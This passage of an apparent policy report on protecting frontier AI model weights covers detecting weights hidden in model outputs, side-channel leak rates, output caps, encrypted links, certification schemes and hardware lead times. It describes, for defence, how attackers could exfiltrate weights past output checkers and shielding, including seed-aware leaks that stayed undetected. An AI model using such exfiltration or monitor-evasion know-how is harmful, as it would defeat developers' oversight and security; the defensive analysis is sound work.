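*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test for detecting weights smuggled out in a model's responses. The test adds up evidence after every response and keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long it runs. On four models, it quickly detected attackers who ignored the sampling seed. Some attackers who took the seed into account sent a few hundredths of a bit per token and were still undetected after 250 responses.

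At 0.03 bits per token, a service producing a million tokens a second would leak 30 kbit/s. Stealing the whole model would take more than eight years, giving the test an enormous number of further responses in which to detect the theft. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, and an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights may need only that key. Keys therefore have to stay in hardware that the inference server can't read.

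Neither method protects against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the second computer would produce the same output.

### Leaks around the official link

A cap on the fibre is only useful if every other way out is slower. MIRI's survey lists several that researchers have demonstrated. Ordinary memory chips can send radio signals through a 15-centimetre concrete wall at 100 kbit/s, which would extract the trillion-weight model in two and a half years. Software that varies a processor's power consumption can send 1 kbit/s along power lines, which would take more than 250 years. Purpose-built devices are much faster. One pair used sound to send 17 Mbit/s through 6 centimetres of steel, enough to extract the model in five days, although an attacker would need to install hardware on both sides of the steel.

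The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate of any such channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the available frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Designers can therefore limit a leak by narrowing the frequency range, weakening the signal or adding noise. To hold a channel 1 GHz wide to 1 kbit/s, they must keep the signal 62 decibels below the noise. The 100-decibel shielding that the SL5 draft specifies for racks would do this unless the transmitter inside was more than 6,000 times as strong as the noise outside. MIRI reports that tests of such shielding covered radio frequencies from 100 MHz to 10 GHz, so sound and power lines need their own protection.

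The same theorem could help limit the capacity of the official link. If the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, an electrical filter that passes only 100 kHz limits the link to about 1 Mbit/s, whatever the software does. Real filters don't cut off perfectly, so testers would have to measure the remaining capacity. The device should also send fixed-size blocks at fixed times, so that an attacker can't encode extra information in their size or timing.

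MIRI estimates that equipment to limit side channels to a few kilobits per second would cost less than 1 percent of what the cluster it protects costs. The estimate is based on three weeks of research and is for inspectors enforcing a treaty, which a cheater fails to evade if caught even once. A weight thief may not care about being caught after copying the weights, so an SL5 facility would probably need more protection than that amount would buy.

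### Disagreement over output limits

Specialists disagree about how much an output cap can achieve. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, even though compression reduces the amount a thief has to send. Thiergart and colleagues rely on a cap to hold when every other defence has failed. Rinberg and colleagues rely more on checking the model's answers, because a public service may have to send out hundreds of gigabytes a day.

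Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different uses. A cap works well for a laboratory whose staff read most of the output but badly for a popular service. RAND's 2024 interviewees also disagreed about whether an attacker could calculate the weights from the model's normal answers, which is harder to resolve. If that is practical, the number and choice of queries matter more than the number of bits, and limiting each customer's queries may be more useful than slowing the link.

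Caps also do little to protect small secrets. A 700-token summary of a new training method would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in 12 milliseconds. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the ideas behind better models, notes that they can also leak through conversations or visible screens.

### Encrypted links between sites

The SL5 network can include several data centers and offices. The draft requires two encryptors at each end of a link between these sites and sets a minimum certification level for them. The inner encryptor encrypts the data with its own key, and the outer one encrypts the result with another. Buying them from two manufacturers helps less if both products use the same chip or cryptographic software, so buyers should compare the parts as well as the brand names.

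Two devices in series fail more often than one. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and traffic stops whenever either fails, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year. A second pair in parallel could reduce that to about two minutes a year if failures were independent. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how backups should be arranged. They are right to require the link to stop when an encryptor fails, because an attacker could otherwise break one to expose the traffic.

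Even encrypted traffic has to run through a protected distribution system wherever it leaves the weight enclave's hardened rooms. The system uses hardened conduit and alarms to deter tapping. It is practical between buildings on one campus but would be very expensive across a country.

### Training across isolated sites

The main problem with training one model across several sites is the amount of data that has to leave each enclave, which encryption doesn't reduce. The sites regularly exchange updates, and a full update has as many numbers as the model has weights. A cap on outbound data that makes the weights impractically slow to steal therefore also makes the updates impractically slow to send.

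For a trillion-weight model, an update with two bytes per weight is 2 terabytes. If the sites exchanged an update every 10 seconds, each would need a 1.6 Tbit/s connection. At 1 Mbit/s, a single update would take 185 days. Compression reduces the amount of data to send, but a thief could use the same compression on the weights.

Sites can exchange updates less often. MIRI notes that training can work with far less bandwidth at a moderate loss of efficiency. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, let groups of machines train separately for 500 steps between exchanges, though on models with at most 400 million weights. At 10 seconds a step, exchanging updates once a day would mean 8,640 steps between exchanges, about 17 times as many as DiLoCo's 500.

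Two sites could start with the same weights and train separately for most of a day. Each would then write its update to encrypted drives, which a guarded courier would take to the other site. Both sites would combine the updates and start again. If the exchange takes four hours and the accelerators wait, the laboratory loses a sixth of its computing time. A courier who delivers 2 terabytes in four hours averages 1.1 Gbit/s, so the delay is a bigger problem than the capacity.

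Over 90 days, the sites would combine their work 90 times, compared with 777,600 times if they did so at every step. Their copies of the model could drift apart between exchanges and learn less from the same amount of computation. Thiergart and colleagues propose the method for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Infrequent updates may do less harm there because each site can spend much of the day generating attempts. A laboratory could test this cheaply by training a small model on two clusters in the same building and imposing an artificial 24-hour delay.

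Drives also bring back the malware risk that isolation was supposed to reduce. The receiving site should read them with a simple device that accepts only a list of numbers of the expected length. Even then, a compromised site could send numbers that sabotage the shared model.

The exchange would also conflict with RAND's 2024 benchmark if the benchmark's limits on outgoing data applied between enclaves. With limits of 1 percent of the weights per drive and 50 gigabytes a month, a 2-terabyte update would need 200 drives and use 40 months' allowance in one day. A laboratory that wants to train across sites would need a separate rule for transfers between equally protected enclaves, with keys sent separately from the couriers.

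### Devices still to build

Thiergart and colleagues give no target speeds for the missing equipment. The targets below are judgements based on the calculations above, for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights.

| Device | Target | Reason for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound diode with filters for AI data | 10 Gbit/s with every filter on | Admits a petabyte in about nine days |
| Outbound limiter for a laboratory | A fixed total between 10 kbit/s and 1 Mbit/s | A full theft takes between 93 days and 25 years |
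| Answer checker for a public service | 1 million tokens a second, with hidden capacity cut 1,000-fold | Taking a quarter of the weights at 4 bits needs almost two years |
| Encryptor pair between sites | 10 Gbit/s | Enough for ordinary laboratory traffic; training at every step would need 1.6 Tbit/s |
| Transfer station for physical media | 31 Gbit/s | Reads a 14-terabyte checkpoint in an hour |

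The outbound limiter is the best place to start because it is a small device made from well-understood parts and doesn't need a chip vendor's cooperation. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has also already funded related work on hardware isolation. The limiter's builders could give testers full control of every machine inside a mock enclave and ask them to send out as much data as they can. The limiter passes if the total, including any data hidden in timing or signal strength, never exceeds the cap.

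The answer checker needs more research. A useful prototype would run a model with several hundred billion weights across many accelerators, where rounding differences may be harder to predict than in the published tests. Testers should know exactly how the checker works and try to get both a large file and a single key past it. For the inbound filters, engineers can already build fast readers for text, images and arrays of numbers, but filtering out poisoned training data depends on detecting it, which remains an unsolved problem.

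## Certifying the equipment and the facility

A developer that buys an encryptor, a filter or an accelerator can examine only a small part of it. Under a certification scheme, a laboratory or government agency examines the product once for all buyers. But most of the schemes relevant to SL5 were set up to protect government information, and some are closed to private companies whose weights are not classified.

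The times for FIPS 140-3 in this table reflect recent cases on NIST's lists, and the others are rough estimates.

| Scheme | What it approves | Use to a private developer | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | A product or component, against stated claims | Can buy certified products | 6 months to 2 years |
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module | Can buy certified products | 6 to 13 months after laboratory tests |
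| NSA Type 1 | An encryptor for classified information | Needs a government contract | Several years |
| Commercial Solutions for Classified | Two layers of commercial encryption | Can copy the published designs | Months |
| Raise the Bar | A cross-domain solution | Can copy the principles | A year or more |
| ICD 705 | A secure room or building | Needs a government sponsor for accreditation | As long as construction |

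### Components and cryptographic modules

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes a "security target" that defines the part under evaluation and the threats it should withstand, and an accredited laboratory checks the product against it. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thorough the check was. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions. From EAL4 it also examines source code or circuit designs, and at EAL7 the vendor must supply formal proofs about the design.

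A higher Common Criteria assurance level doesn't mean that the evaluation covered more threats. A chip could reach EAL7, the highest level, with a security target that excludes physical attack, and the certificate would then be no evidence that the chip resists a probe on its memory wires. Buyers should read the security target before they look at the level.

The US scheme relies less on these levels and evaluates products against protection profiles, each a standard set of requirements for one type of product. There appears to be no profile for AI accelerators. The closest may be one from DSC iTC, an international technical group, for small security components that are embedded in a larger device and that its main operating system cannot access directly. A vendor could use it to certify the root of trust inside an accelerator, but the certificate would not cover the compute cores, the high-bandwidth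 memory (HBM) or the links to other chips.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-3) is a US government standard for hardware or software that uses encryption to protect sensitive but unclassified information. It defines four security levels. Level 1 has few physical requirements, and Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence. A Level 3 device must also erase its keys if someone opens its cover. A Level 4 device must detect intrusion from any direction and resist faults caused by abnormal voltage or temperature.

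In FIPS validation, the vendor decides which parts of a device belong to the module. An accelerator could contain a validated encryption engine and still keep unencrypted weights in its HBM if the vendor left the HBM outside the module. FIPS laboratories also don't look for hidden circuits added at the factory.

### Equipment and rooms for classified information

The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies Type 1 encryptors for classified information. It examines each device's design, the stray signals the device gives off, and how the manufacturer builds and delivers it. Certification can take years, so the NSA also runs Commercial Solutions for Classified, which lets agencies use two independent layers of commercial encryption. The NSA publishes the designs and lists the approved products, and each agency registers its system. The published design for linking sites closely resembles the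 SL5 draft's pair of encryptors. A private developer can follow that design but can't register a system that holds no government secrets.

The NSA's "Raise the Bar" rules for cross-domain solutions require every transfer to go through several independently built filters that nobody can bypass, and require hardware to enforce the separation between networks. Laboratories test each product before the NSA approves it. These rules suit the filters an SL5 network needs, but a filter that meets them could still pass stolen weights hidden in a well-formed answer.

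ICD 705 is the US intelligence community's directive for secure rooms. An accrediting official approves the construction plan before work begins and inspects the result. The directive covers walls, doors, alarms and shielding, while a separate process covers the computers inside. Thiergart and colleagues report that the directive requires guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers and within 5 minutes if they are not. A developer can't lock up the weights while the cluster is running, so it should plan for 5 minutes, which determines how many guard posts a large campus needs.

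### Current waits for FIPS 140-3

A laboratory tests a module and then submits a report to a validation programme that NIST runs with the Canadian government. In 2024, the programme had such a long backlog that it offered provisional validation to modules submitted before that year. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3 since reviews began in 2022.

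The backlog had shrunk considerably by late 2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries on 26 November and gave details for 173. Reviewers were working on 69 of these, and another 51 were waiting for laboratories to answer comments. Only 13 were waiting for a review to start, nine of them for 29 days or less. The other four were SK hynix storage drives that had been waiting since 2025, possibly because of an unpaid fee.

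Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing company, estimated the queue at about 13 to 15 months in October 2025 and forecast that it would disappear by mid-2026. The list suggests he was nearly right. But it gives only the date each module reached its current stage, so it understates the total time.

A security engine for Amazon's server cards was on NIST's list for at least 377 days before it reached the final stage in June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which is based on archived copies of the list. It spent 329 of those days waiting for a reviewer, 25 in review, and 23 having comments resolved. An Intel network module took 341 days, including 250 before its review began, according to sec-certs.

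More recent submissions appear to move faster. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) expected validation before the end of the year. On 26 November, 191 days later, NIST's reviewers were still resolving comments.

Nvidia aims to release new data center accelerators about once a year. The timeline below is for a hypothetical accelerator that goes on sale on 1 January 2027 with an encryption module the vendor wants to certify. It assumes laboratory testing takes six months and the vendor updates the module's firmware every quarter. The faster case uses the 226 days from SafeLogic's submission to the end of 2026, and the slower case the Amazon module's 377 days.

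| Event | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator goes on sale and testing begins | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Laboratory submits its report | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Next accelerator goes on sale | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| First accelerator's module receives its certificate | 12 February 2028 | 12 July 2028 |
| Firmware updates since the tested version | 4 | 6 |

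Even in the faster case, the certificate arrives after the next accelerator is released. Vendors can save time by testing early samples or by using the same encryption module in several generations. Some, including Samsung and Kioxia, already certify a small part of a chip separately, which NIST lists as a "sub-chip" module.

None of the 173 modules with details came from Nvidia or AMD. Either company might already have validated modules, because the list includes only unfinished cases. A buyer should ask for the certificate number and check which part of the accelerator it covers.

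### What happens when firmware changes

A FIPS certificate applies to particular versions of the hardware and firmware. On the website for a project to automate validation, NIST acknowledges that a patch can invalidate the tested configuration and that, under the existing process, a module can't be updated quickly without losing its validated status. The project published a draft guide in April 2026.

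Until validation gets faster, operators will often have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and corrected firmware without a certificate. The corrected version will usually be safer for model weights. An SL5 developer should therefore program its key server to accept any firmware version the developer has approved, even if it isn't certified. Staff should record how each approved version differs from the last certified one.

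A certificate can also become less useful even if the module doesn't change. Laboratories test software modules on particular operating systems and processors, so a new server may fall outside the tested conditions. NIST also keeps FIPS 140-3 modules on its active list for only five years. It planned to move all modules validated under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list after 21 September 2026. Federal agencies could then keep using those modules in existing systems but not buy them for new ones.

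Common Criteria has a simpler process for minor changes, in which the vendor explains why they don't affect security. A major change requires another evaluation, and new firmware for an accelerator's command processor would probably count as major.

### Why no scheme certifies a whole cluster

A certification scheme cannot approve a cluster just by certifying each part, because each certificate assumes conditions that another part may not provide. For instance, Nvidia relies on AMD and Intel to protect the host's memory, but both exclude interposer attacks from their security claims. A testing laboratory could therefore confirm every vendor's claims and still miss such an attack.

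A cluster also changes too often to be certified in one exact configuration. At Meta's 2024 failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 47 interruptions a day, some of which require new parts, so the certificate could be out of date within hours. The certifier would have to approve a range of configurations and the rules for moving between them, which is much harder to evaluate.

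The US government approves complete systems for its own use. An official reviews the certificates, test results and remaining weaknesses, then decides whether to accept the risk. This "authorization to operate" could cover a cluster that handles government data, but it is one official's judgement about that system and its use. The official would also have to apply catalogues of security controls written mainly for ordinary computer systems.

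The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined how well widely used security standards fit a data center where one company trains its own frontier models. The standards included NIST's general catalogues, as well as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which companies commonly use to reassure customers. Many of the requirements still apply, but they are designed for networks where most important traffic crosses the edge and can be inspected there. Most training traffic passes between accelerators, where there are no such inspection points and the volume may be too high to monitor.

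The foundation also found that the standards don't adequately protect checkpoints and, outside classified settings, rarely require enough shielding against stray signals. A company could therefore pass a SOC 2 audit without examining several of SL5's main problems.

### New standards for AI data centers

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, states that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. It recommends developing one in phases, starting with current best practice and ending with protection against sophisticated states. Governments could then refer to the standard in procurement and export rules.

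NIST has begun this work with the draft SP 800-239, published for comment in July 2026. In it, Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center's computing environment into areas for computing, storage, outside access and management, and analyze the threats to each. They leave buildings, power, cooling, staff and supply chains to a related project. The draft is meant to lay the groundwork for security guidelines, so nobody can certify a data center against it.

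Guo and Tomlinson also explain that a traditional audit suits these facilities poorly because the auditor sees the system at one moment, while its models, data and software keep changing. They call for automated, real-time records of who handled which data. For an SL5 cluster, such records could show whether each machine was running approved firmware on a given day, provided an attacker couldn't alter them.

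Developers already have a detailed list of requirements for a lower security level. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 ways of attacking model weights, and RAND designed them for developers to introduce step by step within 6 to 12 months.

The list adapts the same NIST catalogue as the SL5 draft, so a developer could use one set of records for both. Starting with SL3 makes sense for most developers, because its controls are useful even to those that never attempt SL5. But they can't leave all the SL5 work until SL3 is finished, since buildings and chips take much longer than a year.

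### Choosing encryptors and accreditors

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough for the encryptors between sites or they need to be Type 1. The draft sets Level 3 as the minimum and notes that Type 1 may be preferable if the government cooperates. The NSA designs the requirements for Type 1 equipment with state attackers in mind. But the equipment comes with government rules on custody and keys, and a developer that relies on it could lose access if its contract ends.

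This choice probably matters less for the weights than it seems, because large transfers between weight enclaves have to travel on physical media, so a complete model should never cross these encryptors. An attacker who broke both encryptors could still read research secrets and might gain a route into the isolated network. A developer could start with two Level 3 encryptors arranged according to the NSA's published commercial design, pay for an independent review of their source code, and leave room to install Type 1 devices later.

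The task force is also unsure how much to trust a company's accreditation of its own building. Under the draft, the chief security officer or site security manager replaces the government official, but works for a company that may lose millions of dollars for each day a finished data center stands empty. A government inspector has no such stake and may know of classified attack methods, but normally inspects only buildings that an agency sponsors.

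Government accreditation also has limits. IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, but many of those breaches have little to do with the quality of the building, so they are weak evidence against accrediting buildings.

Other industries may offer a model for outside enforcement. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to comply with security standards, and all three have government regulators. Until AI has a similar regulator, developers could hire inspectors with experience of government facilities, have them report directly to the board, and give them the power to keep a building closed.

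No matter who accredits the building, the developer should keep construction records that would satisfy a government official. Inspectors can't easily see inside a finished wall, so they need photographs of each layer and proof of where the materials came from. These records cost little during construction and could save the developer from opening the walls later.

### Certification compared with expert attacks

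Certified products can have serious flaws for years. In 2017, researchers showed that a certified cryptographic library in Infineon security chips generated weak keys, which forced Estonia to replace the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. In 2024, the French company NinjaLab extracted a secret key through a side channel in another Infineon library and reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 of the highest-level Common Criteria evaluations.

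Red-teaming, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission, can find problems that certification misses. The experts can combine small weaknesses in several products, deceive staff and test the firmware currently running. In 2024, RAND advised AI developers to hire outside teams to imitate the attackers the developers expect.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence about security than a successful one, which proves that there is a vulnerability. If a team makes ten independent attempts and all of them fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. That figure applies only to attackers as capable as the team. Twenty experts working for a year put in 20 person-years, while a top-priority state operation with 1,000 people over three years puts in 3,000, or 150 times as many.

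The developer can narrow this gap by giving the team advantages that a state would need years to acquire, such as full design documents, an employee's badge, an administrator's account and a server with a part altered before delivery. Engineers can also plant a software flaw in the system and tell the team where it is, to imitate a state's stock of secret flaws. RAND's SL5 benchmark is similar in that testers attack each of the eight security layers separately.

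At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, a permanent team of 20 would cost $10 million a year, which is modest for a frontier developer. The team could start on SL3 systems now. Certification still works better for properties that attackers can't easily test from outside, such as the quality of random numbers, the shielding in a wall or the way a factory handles keys. It also gives vendors the fixed target they need before they commit to a design. But a product can lose its market during years of evaluation, and Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled its VAX security kernel before its evaluation was complete.

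The attack team also creates a risk, because its members know the system's weaknesses and a state could recruit one of them or steal their reports. They need the same vetting as staff who handle the weights, and their reports of unfixed weaknesses should stay inside the isolated network.

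## How long earlier security hardware took to reach use

Certification comes at the end of a development project, after most of the time has passed. Seven earlier security technologies resemble the components still missing for SL5. Five reached customers, between 5.5 and about 15 years after researchers published a working design. CHERI has apparently not reached customers yet, and Digital's VAX security kernel never did. The median is 12 years, but it depends heavily on which event counts as the start, and companies that built security chips for their own systems seem to have needed far less time.

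### Seven lead times

Each figure in the table measures the time from when researchers published a design that ran on hardware to when customers could buy or rent a finished product and protect their own secrets with it. Reconfigurable chips and modified commercial devices count as hardware, but simulators don't. Research boards don't count as finished products. seL4 and the VAX security kernel are software, but their makers faced the same proofs, evaluations and cautious buyers as chip designers.

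| Technology | First published working design | First product in real use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU confidential computing | Graviton, October 2018 | Nvidia H100's confidential mode, April 2024 | 5.5 |
| IBM's secure coprocessors | ABYSS prototypes, 1987 | IBM 4758, 1997 | About 10 |
| Encrypted memory, Intel | AEGIS, June 2005 | SGX, October 2015 | 10.4 |
| Encrypted memory, AMD | AEGIS, June 2005 | EPYC server processors, June 2017 | 12.0 |
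| CHERI | Prototype processor, June 2014 | None confirmed by October 2026 | Over 12 |
| seL4 | Verified kernel, October 2009 | NIO electric cars, about 2024 | About 15 |
| VAX security kernel | Paper of 1990; prototype ran in 1984 | Cancelled in 1990 | Never |

The median is 12.0 years, the time for AMD's memory encryption, if the two unfinished cases are included, and 10.4 years if they are not. They can be included because the median depends only on where they rank. CHERI has already taken longer than AMD's memory encryption, and the VAX kernel counts as longer than every other case.

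seL4 is the hardest to date. Its early users were mostly defence projects, such as an unmanned Boeing helicopter that flew with it in tests, and NIO's cars appear to be the first mass-market product. Anyone who counts an earlier defence system would get a shorter time. Heiser and Elphinstone, two of seL4's creators, note that commercial versions of L4, the family of kernels it belongs to, run on a large scale and in safety-critical systems. Those versions spread without a complete proof.

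The CHERI project began in 2010. Arm delivered its first Morello boards, for research only, in January 2022, 7.6 years after the 2014 CHERI paper. Codasip announced a CHERI processor design for chip makers to license in 2023. The first product in ordinary use will probably be a small device, perhaps one built around SCI's ICENI microcontroller.

### Other ways to set the clock

The two encrypted-memory times would be 4.6 years longer if counted from the first serious proposal, in November 2000. *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper Resistant Software*, by Lie, Thekkath and colleagues, proposed XOM, a processor that encrypts all data leaving the chip, but described a set of features rather than a working machine. The first hardware came from MIT, where Suh, O'Donnell and colleagues built their design on reconfigurable chips and described it in *Design and Implementation of the AEGIS Single-Chip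 Secure Processor*. Counting from a November 2004 MIT memo with nearly the same title, rather than from that paper, would add seven months.

| Start and end of the clock | Intel SGX | AMD | GPU confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal to first usable product | 14.9 years | 16.6 years | 5.5 years |
| Working design to first usable product | 10.4 years | 12.0 years | 5.5 years |
| Working design to first chips shipped | 10.2 years | 12.0 years | 4.0 years |
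| Vendor's own announcement to first usable product | 2.3 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |

The bottom row shows why vendors' roadmaps can make secure hardware look quick to develop. A processor takes several years to design, so Intel must have been working on SGX long before announcing it. The short times apply only to features that a vendor has already put into a chip.

The times are longer if measured to a stricter end date, such as the opening of a large cloud service. Google opened the first large cloud service based on AMD's memory encryption to testers in July 2020, three years after the chips went on sale and 15 years after the AEGIS paper.

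### Graviton and the H100

Graviton, designed mainly by Microsoft researchers, protected a program's data from the host by changing the GPU's command processor, which receives the host's instructions. The researchers tested it on ordinary Nvidia GPUs by emulating the new hardware features in software, and measured slowdowns of 17 to 33 percent.

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and started shipping it that autumn, but buyers could not yet use its confidential computing mode because the software wasn't ready. Nvidia opened a preview in July 2023 and gave all customers access in April 2024, about 18 months after the first chips shipped.

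This was still the fastest case in the table. Nvidia controlled the chip, its firmware and its driver. Microsoft had done the research and, as a large cloud provider, was also a likely customer. AMD had been selling suitable protected virtual machines since 2021, so the host side was ready.

Like Graviton, the H100 left out some of the hardest work, because it doesn't encrypt its own memory. The 5.5 years are therefore how long a deliberately limited feature took. Eight years after Graviton, customers still can't buy an accelerator whose maker claims it will resist a state that opens the chip package.

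### SGX reached the market and then lost its keys

Intel's engineers first described SGX publicly at a workshop in Tel Aviv in June 2013. *Innovative instructions and software model for isolated execution* (McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, 2013) presented it as a way for developers to run confidential code on ordinary PCs under the usual operating system.

Intel's *Product Change Notification* (2015) announced a change to 21 desktop and server processors that would let customers enable SGX. Intel had started selling this generation of chips in August 2015. The changed chips kept the same product codes and silicon revision, and differed only in the numbers that identify each chip's exact version and in what Intel called a minor manufacturing configuration change. The end date in the table, 26 October 2015, is Intel's forecast of the first deliveries. It could be wrong by some weeks because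 deliveries depended on how quickly the old stock ran out.

Serious flaws appeared within two years. Intel's *SGX Update* (2017) announced fixes for two generations of processors and rated the problem critical, at 9.0 out of 10. In January 2018, researchers told Intel about a much worse attack, according to the American Technion Society's *Researchers Break Through Intel SGX* (2018). In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues used only software to exploit a flaw in speculative execution and read protected data from the processor's cache. They extracted the keys that sign SGX's attestations and could then forge attestations from a genuine machine. They reported that this affected millions of devices.

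Intel fixed the flaw and replaced the keys, but other attacks followed. In 2019, researchers used software to lower the processor's voltage until SGX made errors that revealed secrets. Intel began removing SGX from consumer processors in 2021 and extended it to large servers. The server version could protect hundreds of gigabytes of memory, up from 128 MB in the first version, but to achieve this Intel gave up the freshness protection that would have resisted the interposer attacks of 2025.

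SGX took more than ten years to get from a working research design to customers, and researchers extracted its attestation keys less than three years later. An SL5 planner may care more about when a product first withstands expert attack, which SGX has not yet done, than about when it goes on sale.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, conceived its VAX security kernel in 1981. The kernel divided one VAX computer into several virtual machines so that people with different security clearances could share it. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the kernel kept the standard interfaces of Digital's two operating systems so that customers could keep their software. Digital wanted an A1 rating, the highest in the Orange Book, the US government's criteria for evaluating secure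 computers.

A feasibility study for Digital's security kernel was favourable in 1982, and engineers had a research prototype running by 1984. Full tests with outside users did not begin until late 1989, when the kernel contained almost 50,000 executable statements. The tests went well and the developers expected to get their A1 rating, although they had not completed the formal specification. Digital cancelled the product in 1990 and never sold it.

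Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, blames an insufficient market. He managed the group and made the decision himself, though some colleagues thought there were enough buyers. But the long development had made the kernel harder to sell. The computer it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models. Engineers had left out Ethernet support to save time, which potential users criticized. Many customers were also moving from shared computers to individual workstations, and US export controls would have interfered with sales even to close allies.

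The kernel was technically good, but it arrived too late to succeed. Digital had plans to address most of the complaints but didn't believe sales would ever repay the cost.

### Consoles, phones and cloud operators

In November 2005, five months after the AEGIS paper, Microsoft released the Xbox 360. Its IBM-built processor encrypted the hypervisor's memory and checked it for changes. Because this protection served Microsoft rather than the console's owners, it doesn't count under the table's rule. PC owners got something similar almost ten years later.

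Microsoft had a strong reason to hurry, because console makers earn much of their profit from games and every pirated copy could cost the company money. In May 2002, Andrew Huang, then at MIT, described how he had extracted a secret key from the original Xbox by tapping the wires between two chips.

The times in the table start from events that outsiders can date, because Microsoft, Apple and Amazon did not publish working designs before they released the products below. Engineers may have begun earlier, so the real times were probably longer.

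| Product | Dated event | First use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360's encrypted memory | Huang's report, May 2002 | November 2005 | 3.5 |
| Apple's Secure Enclave | Purchase of the fingerprint-sensor company AuthenTec, July 2012 | iPhone 5s, September 2013 | 1.2 |
| Amazon's Nitro system | Purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs, January 2015 | New cloud servers, November 2017 | 2.8 |

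Google's Titan security chip gives no usable start date at all, because Google was already using it when it announced it in 2017.

In each case, one company controlled the whole system, could change the hardware and software together, and had few outside programs to support. Apple could add a separate security processor to a phone without asking other companies to support it, whereas Intel had to fit SGX into computers from hundreds of manufacturers. The companies that controlled their whole systems also knew what they stood to lose, whether game sales or the trust of cloud customers.

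Microsoft's Pluton security processor suggests that the time hardware takes to reach use depends heavily on who controls the system. Microsoft introduced the design in its own Xbox One in 2013, but the first Windows PCs with Pluton appeared only in 2022, because they required cooperation from AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and the PC makers. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft may not have started trying to bring Pluton to PCs until several years after the console's release.

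Fast development didn't make these products weak, but they faced different attackers. Microsoft patched the Xbox 360's early software flaws. In 2011, hobbyists found that a short pulse on the processor's reset line could make it skip a check on its start-up code, which a state would probably have discovered sooner.

An AI developer that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, is in much the same position as these companies. A developer that combines Nvidia accelerators with Intel or AMD hosts is closer to the PC market. Nvidia's Vera host processor may help, because one supplier would then be responsible for both chips.

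### Forgotten failures

People tend to remember technologies that succeeded, which makes lead times look shorter than they were. Lipner counts 76 Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Only 15 were in the three highest classes, including four at A1. The only high-assurance product he found still on sale in 2014 was a descendant of SCOMP, a Honeywell system that earned an A1 rating in the mid-1980s and sold fewer than 30 units.

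Even that list leaves out projects that ended before their evaluation, such as the VAX kernel. Other technologies reached customers and then disappeared. Intel's MPX, which checked pointer bounds in hardware, shipped in the same generation of processors as SGX, but few programs used it and Intel dropped it within a few years.

If the table omits six projects that never shipped, the middle case of the resulting 13 is a failure and there is no median lead time. The 12-year figure is therefore better read as the time a project may need if it succeeds.

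The table is also biased in the other direction, because it includes years when nobody was trying very hard. Cloud computing was tiny when MIT published AEGIS, so Intel had little reason to protect programs from the owner of a distant server. A committed buyer could shorten that wait. The published histories don't separate waiting from engineering, so it's unclear how much of SGX's ten years a well-funded programme would have saved.

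### Whether AI will shorten the work

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* is still the best evidence from 2026 that AI can speed up secure design, but its account is self-reported and mainly concerns proofs. Neither that account nor the small published test on Nvidia's open-source accelerator design shows that AI has brought a security chip to customers sooner.

Faster proofs would not have shortened seL4's 15 years by much, because that period is counted from 2009, when its developers had already finished the main proof. All of that time went to other work, such as adapting software and finding customers.

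AI could save more time on a new chip. If verification takes 65 percent of the schedule, the midpoint of the range in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, it takes just under two years of a three-year project. If AI made that work ten times faster, the project would finish about 1.8 years earlier. That would cut a 12-year lead time to 10.2 years, and the 5.5-year lead time for GPU confidential computing to 3.7 years. These estimates are optimistic because engineers do much of the verification while others are still designing the chip.

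Manufacturing is harder to speed up. An advanced chip typically spends three months or more in the factory, and a serious flaw can require another round. Waiting for a FIPS certificate can then add more months. AI might do more to speed up driver software, which delayed the H100's confidential mode, because current AI systems are best at writing and testing code.

Saving a few years could also decide whether a product survives. If Digital had halved the five years between its prototype and the field tests, it could have offered the VAX kernel around 1987, on less outdated hardware. An accelerator vendor that releases a new generation every year has even less time before a security feature is out of date.

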